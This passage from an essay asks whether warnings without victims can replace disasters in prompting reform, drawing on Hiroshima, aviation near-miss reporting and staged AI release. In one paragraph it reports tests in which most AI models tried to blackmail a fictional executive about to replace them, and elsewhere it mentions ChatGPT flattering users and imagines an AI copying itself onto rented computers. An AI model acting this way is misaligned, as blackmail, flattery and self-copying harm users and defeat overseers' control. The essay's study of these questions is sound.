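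Stimson was defending the decision two years later, after Conant had urged him to answer the critics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb*. Still, his reasons weren't foolish. The government could have reduced the risk of an embarrassing failure by explaining the explosion afterwards instead of announcing it in advance. The shortage of bombs would have eased within weeks, since another was due in late August, and the invasion of Japan was not planned until November. But waiting would have meant more deaths, because people were dying all over Asia while the war went on.

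Von Hippel and Yoshida consider what a demonstration near Tokyo might have looked like. A night explosion over the middle of Tokyo Bay would have done no damage on land, leaving officials no ruins to inspect. Few of them would have seen the flash, which would have faded to a tenth of its peak in about eight seconds. A bomb over the forested mountains within 50 kilometres of the city would have flattened and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide. They think this might have impressed the government as much as the destruction of two distant cities did.

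Nobody worked out such options at the time. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, writes that the project's scientists put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier but no technical effort into finding a way to end the war with them without bloodshed. He quotes Teller's memoirs, in which Teller concluded some fifty years later that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman. According to *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Truman never heard about the option and never saw Szilard's petition.

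The planners considered the effect of an attack much more carefully. In May the Target Committee (1945) agreed that the first use should be "sufficiently spectacular" for other countries to recognise the weapon's importance. It favoured Kyoto partly because it thought the people there were educated enough to understand the weapon's significance, and Hiroshima partly because nearby hills might concentrate the blast. The main purpose of the bombing was to end the war, and people still argue about whether that could justify it. But choosing a city for how well its destruction will impress others is plainly using the people who live there.

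### Whether Hiroshima taught the lesson

The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Presentation Speech 2024* (2024) estimates that the two bombs killed 120,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that about as many died of burns and radiation in the following months and years.

Teller had hoped that governments would give up war, but they built more bombs. Szilard (1947) wrote that two years had passed without appreciable progress towards a settlement, and that America and Russia were deadlocked. Both countries soon had the hydrogen bomb, a weapon Teller had done more than almost anyone to promote.

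Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) called this the most spectacular event of the past half century. He recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had described nuclear war within a decade as a "mathematical certainty" unless countries disarmed, and that nobody seemed to think Snow was exaggerating. Fear of retaliation helps to explain why America and the Soviet Union didn't attack each other, but it explains much less about the cases Schelling lists in which nuclear powers didn't use their weapons against enemies without them. Israel didn't use nuclear weapons on the Egyptian armies crossing the Suez Canal in 1973, and the Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan without using them.

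Schelling credits a taboo, but horror at Hiroshima didn't produce it straight away. Levine, summarising the lecture, notes that in the 1950s Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, and President Eisenhower said that the United States would treat nuclear weapons as conventional. By 1964 President Johnson was saying that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and he pointed to the 19 years in which nobody had used a nuclear weapon. Hiroshima may have been necessary for the taboo but was not enough to create it, and the taboo seems to have grown stronger with each war in which leaders observed it.

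Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that a demonstration would have done better. They think it might not have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia, or created as strong a taboo as the sight of two ruined cities. Another argument for Teller's view is that if people hadn't learned in 1945 what small atomic bombs do to a city, they might have learned it later from much larger ones.

The United States did hold a demonstration of sorts in July 1946, when it exploded two bombs among old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Journalists and foreign observers attended, including two from the Soviet Union. The first bomb sank only five ships, and many spectators were disappointed. William Laurence of the *New York Times* thought the public lost some of its awe of the bomb as a result. The spectators already knew about Hiroshima, so we can't infer from their reaction how people would have responded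 to a first explosion in 1945. But it supports those who thought an explosion without victims would make too little impression.

A demonstration can have victims even if people are moved away first. Bikini had 167 inhabitants, whom the navy moved to another island after an American officer asked them to give up their home for the good of mankind and to end all wars. They agreed, though they probably did not feel able to refuse, and later tests left the atoll too contaminated for their families to return safely.

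### Other ways to learn

People who run dangerous technologies can now learn about a danger in several ways before it kills anyone. These methods differ in how persuasive they are and in who bears the remaining risk.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to other airlines. In 1976 the government set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Crews who promptly report an unintentional mistake generally escape a penalty. The system has collected more than two million reports.

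The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, according to the Federal Aviation Administration. From February 2009 to January 2025, no large American airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. Much of the improvement came from better instruments and training, and it would be hard to work out how much the reports contributed. Passengers on a flight that nearly crashes haven't agreed to the danger, but reporting the near miss doesn't add to it. The official could start a similar reporting system at the old plants the day she signs the order.

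Exercises let people experience a simulated disaster. In 1997 a team from the National Security Agency attacked the Pentagon's computers using only publicly available methods, and got into important systems within days. The exercise alarmed senior officials and, together with real intrusions that followed, helped persuade the Pentagon to create a unit to defend its networks the next year. Other exercises have achieved little. In 2019 American officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary influenza pandemic that killed 586,000 people. They found that agencies didn't know who was in charge and that supplies would run short, but they had corrected very little of this when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. People may find the results of exercises easy to ignore because almost nobody is at risk during one.

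Researchers can also provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory and publish what they find. In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which 16 AI models from several companies had access to the emails of a fictional firm. Most tried, in at least some runs, to blackmail an executive who was about to replace them. Because the executive was fictional, the tests needed nobody's consent to being blackmailed. Critics called the set-up contrived, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Even so, the AI sceptics in Tetlock's study expected an alarming evaluation to change their views more than a series of deadly incidents would.

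Laboratory work isn't always harmless. In 2022 researchers reported that a program for discovering medicines had generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours after they set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. They withheld the details because publishing a full recipe would have put the public at risk. The break-in at Hugging Face also began as a test, and it harmed a company that had never agreed to take part.

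AI companies often defend staged release, in which weaker or more restricted systems come out first. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four steps over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since argued that releasing systems early lets society learn while the stakes are relatively low. This argument has some merit. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to a worrying degree. The company's tests had not caught the problem, and it withdrew the update within days of users complaining.

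The public bears the risk of these lessons. Users have accepted terms of service, which few of them read, and other people haven't accepted anything. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company denies that it caused his death, but it introduced parental controls the next month. A drug company has to test a new medicine on a small number of informed volunteers before selling it to everyone. Staged release would be easier to defend if it also began with a small number of users who knew what might go wrong.

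Unlike the official who counts on an accident, a company that releases a system in stages doesn't need anyone to come to harm, and would be pleased if nobody did. But it earns money from each stage, and each release tends to attract more investment in the next system. Whether the stakes stay low depends on whether the company is willing to stop when it learns something bad.

### What the disaster would add

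In the version of the break-even example where the smaller disaster saves a net 15,000 lives, reform prevents an expected 500,000 deaths. A demonstration that kills nobody, can't backfire and has a 5 per cent chance of prompting the same reform would save an expected 25,000 lives. The demonstration is therefore better than the disaster, even though it is only a quarter as likely to prompt reform.

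Someone might reply that having both the demonstrations and a disaster would be better still. If so, the disaster should get credit only for what it adds. Suppose each demonstration has an independent 5 per cent chance of bringing about the reform, and a disaster left to chance may come before or after one of them succeeds. A disaster that comes after the reform has passed can't help bring it about, but it can still kill people, escalate or backfire.

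| Demonstrations planned | Chance that all fail | Lives a disaster would add | Lives one more demonstration would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +15,000 | +25,000 |
| 1 | 95% | +10,000 | +23,750 |
| 2 | 90% | +5,250 | +22,560 |
| 3 | 86% | +740 | +21,430 |
| 4 | 81% | −3,550 | +20,360 |

With four demonstrations planned, the disaster does more harm than good, while a fifth demonstration would still be well worth holding.

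Demonstrations to the same audience aren't really independent, since legislators unmoved by the first three will probably ignore the fourth. But they are probably also less likely to respond to a disaster than she had supposed, and a drop of a few percentage points in the chance of reform would wipe out the disaster's benefit. The demonstrations might instead prepare them to understand a disaster if one came, which would raise that chance.

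Franck's worry about starting a race shows that the assumption that a demonstration won't backfire also matters. If a backfire would be as bad after a demonstration as after the disaster, the demonstration does more harm than good once the chance of a backfire exceeds 12.5 per cent. Someone planning to show the world a dangerous new ability should first ask who else would want it.

The official could set off a failure at an empty test site and invite the legislature to watch. On her own figures, a demonstration with a 5 per cent chance of success would save 750 lives in expectation, against 550 for leaving the gap open. Leaving the gap open as well might still maximise the expected number of lives saved, because in her case the accident would add 475 to the number saved by a single demonstration. But she could no longer say that she had nothing else to try, and the workers' objections to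 being used would be as strong as before.

### If people only listen when someone dies

The obvious objection is that people ignore demonstrations because nobody gets hurt. Near-miss experiments give this some support, and so does the January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and a passenger jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people and ended the American airlines' long run of safety. Investigators found that in a little over three years, helicopters and airliners there had come within about a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet between their altitudes, 15,214 times, including 85 when they were much closer. The aviation authorities had these records but didn't close the helicopter route until after the crash.

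This is a weakness of warnings without victims, but the example already allows for it by giving the demonstration a 95 per cent chance of failure. The demonstration would still be better than the disaster unless its chance of success were below 3 per cent. People ignore many disasters too, so a fair comparison has to include the chance that either warning will fail, as well as the deaths the disaster causes.

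Governments sometimes act on a warning that has no known victims. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody could identify anyone it had killed, but within about two years countries signed a treaty to cut the chemicals responsible. It helped that manufacturers expected substitutes to become available. In 1995, before any army had widely used laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, governments agreed to ban them.

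Fiction can also provide a vivid warning. In 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Reagan saw it early and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Historians disagree about how much it affected his later agreements with the Soviet Union, and viewers already knew from Hiroshima that nuclear attacks could happen. Even so, the film reached far more people than a government report would have, without harming anyone.

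At Reagan National, nobody had a duty to respond to the close calls. If a rule had automatically closed a route after a certain number of them, the 85 worst could have led to a closure before anyone died. The official could ask for something similar, such as a law that suspends a new plant's licence if it fails a test. Legislators who have refused to limit an industry now may be more willing to accept limits that apply only if something goes wrong.

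If all this fails, the legislators are to blame for not listening. That is a reason to vote against them or embarrass them, but it doesn't give anyone the right to sacrifice the workers, who are not to blame.

### After a disaster nobody wanted

Suppose the official signs the order, holds her demonstration and starts collecting reports, and an old plant explodes anyway. She then owes the victims an honest account of why it happened. Investigators who don't answer to her should establish the cause, and she should give them everything, including the inspectors' report and the date she first read it. If they find that the accident has no bearing on the new plants, she has to tell the legislature, even though that takes away the argument she needs.

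She also owes the next people at risk a proposal that is ready to use. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) advise governments to stop trying to predict the most likely AI crisis and to ask what they would need to be able to do in many different ones. A government could ask who would notice if an AI model copied itself onto rented computers tomorrow, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it would have to shut the computers down. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its greatest risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans didn't allow for a virus that spreads from people without symptoms.

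In a small trial of their method, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government powers against a range of imagined crises. They treat the results as tentative because few people did the rating. The ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they tried, so a government could work on both before deciding how likely a disaster is. When they imagined people losing control of AI, as many as 12 of the 13 powers had no substitute, so a single gap could defeat the whole response.

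Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to go further and build the means to halt AI development, such as ways of monitoring chips, before there is the political will to use them. They also call for emergency plans that cover learning the right lessons as well as limiting the immediate harm. Many people who don't share their view that a halt will be needed could accept these preparations, as they would a fire alarm in a building they think is safe.

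Preparation of this kind is useful even if the disaster never comes, and some of it makes the disaster less likely. Someone who is ready to use a disaster but doesn't want one publishes her proposal now, in case it persuades people without an accident, while someone who wants a disaster might hold the proposal back until it would have the most effect.

Hiroshima's survivors have made the most use of the bombing as a warning. For years they met with silence and stigma, and many were ill. In her Nobel lecture, *International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN)*, Setsuko Thurlow (2017) said of them, "We were not content to be victims." They told anyone who would listen what the bomb had done to their families, and in 2024 their movement, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards a world without nuclear weapons. The Target Committee had counted on their city's destruction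 to impress the world, without asking them, but the survivors chose to tell people about it so that it would never happen to anyone else.
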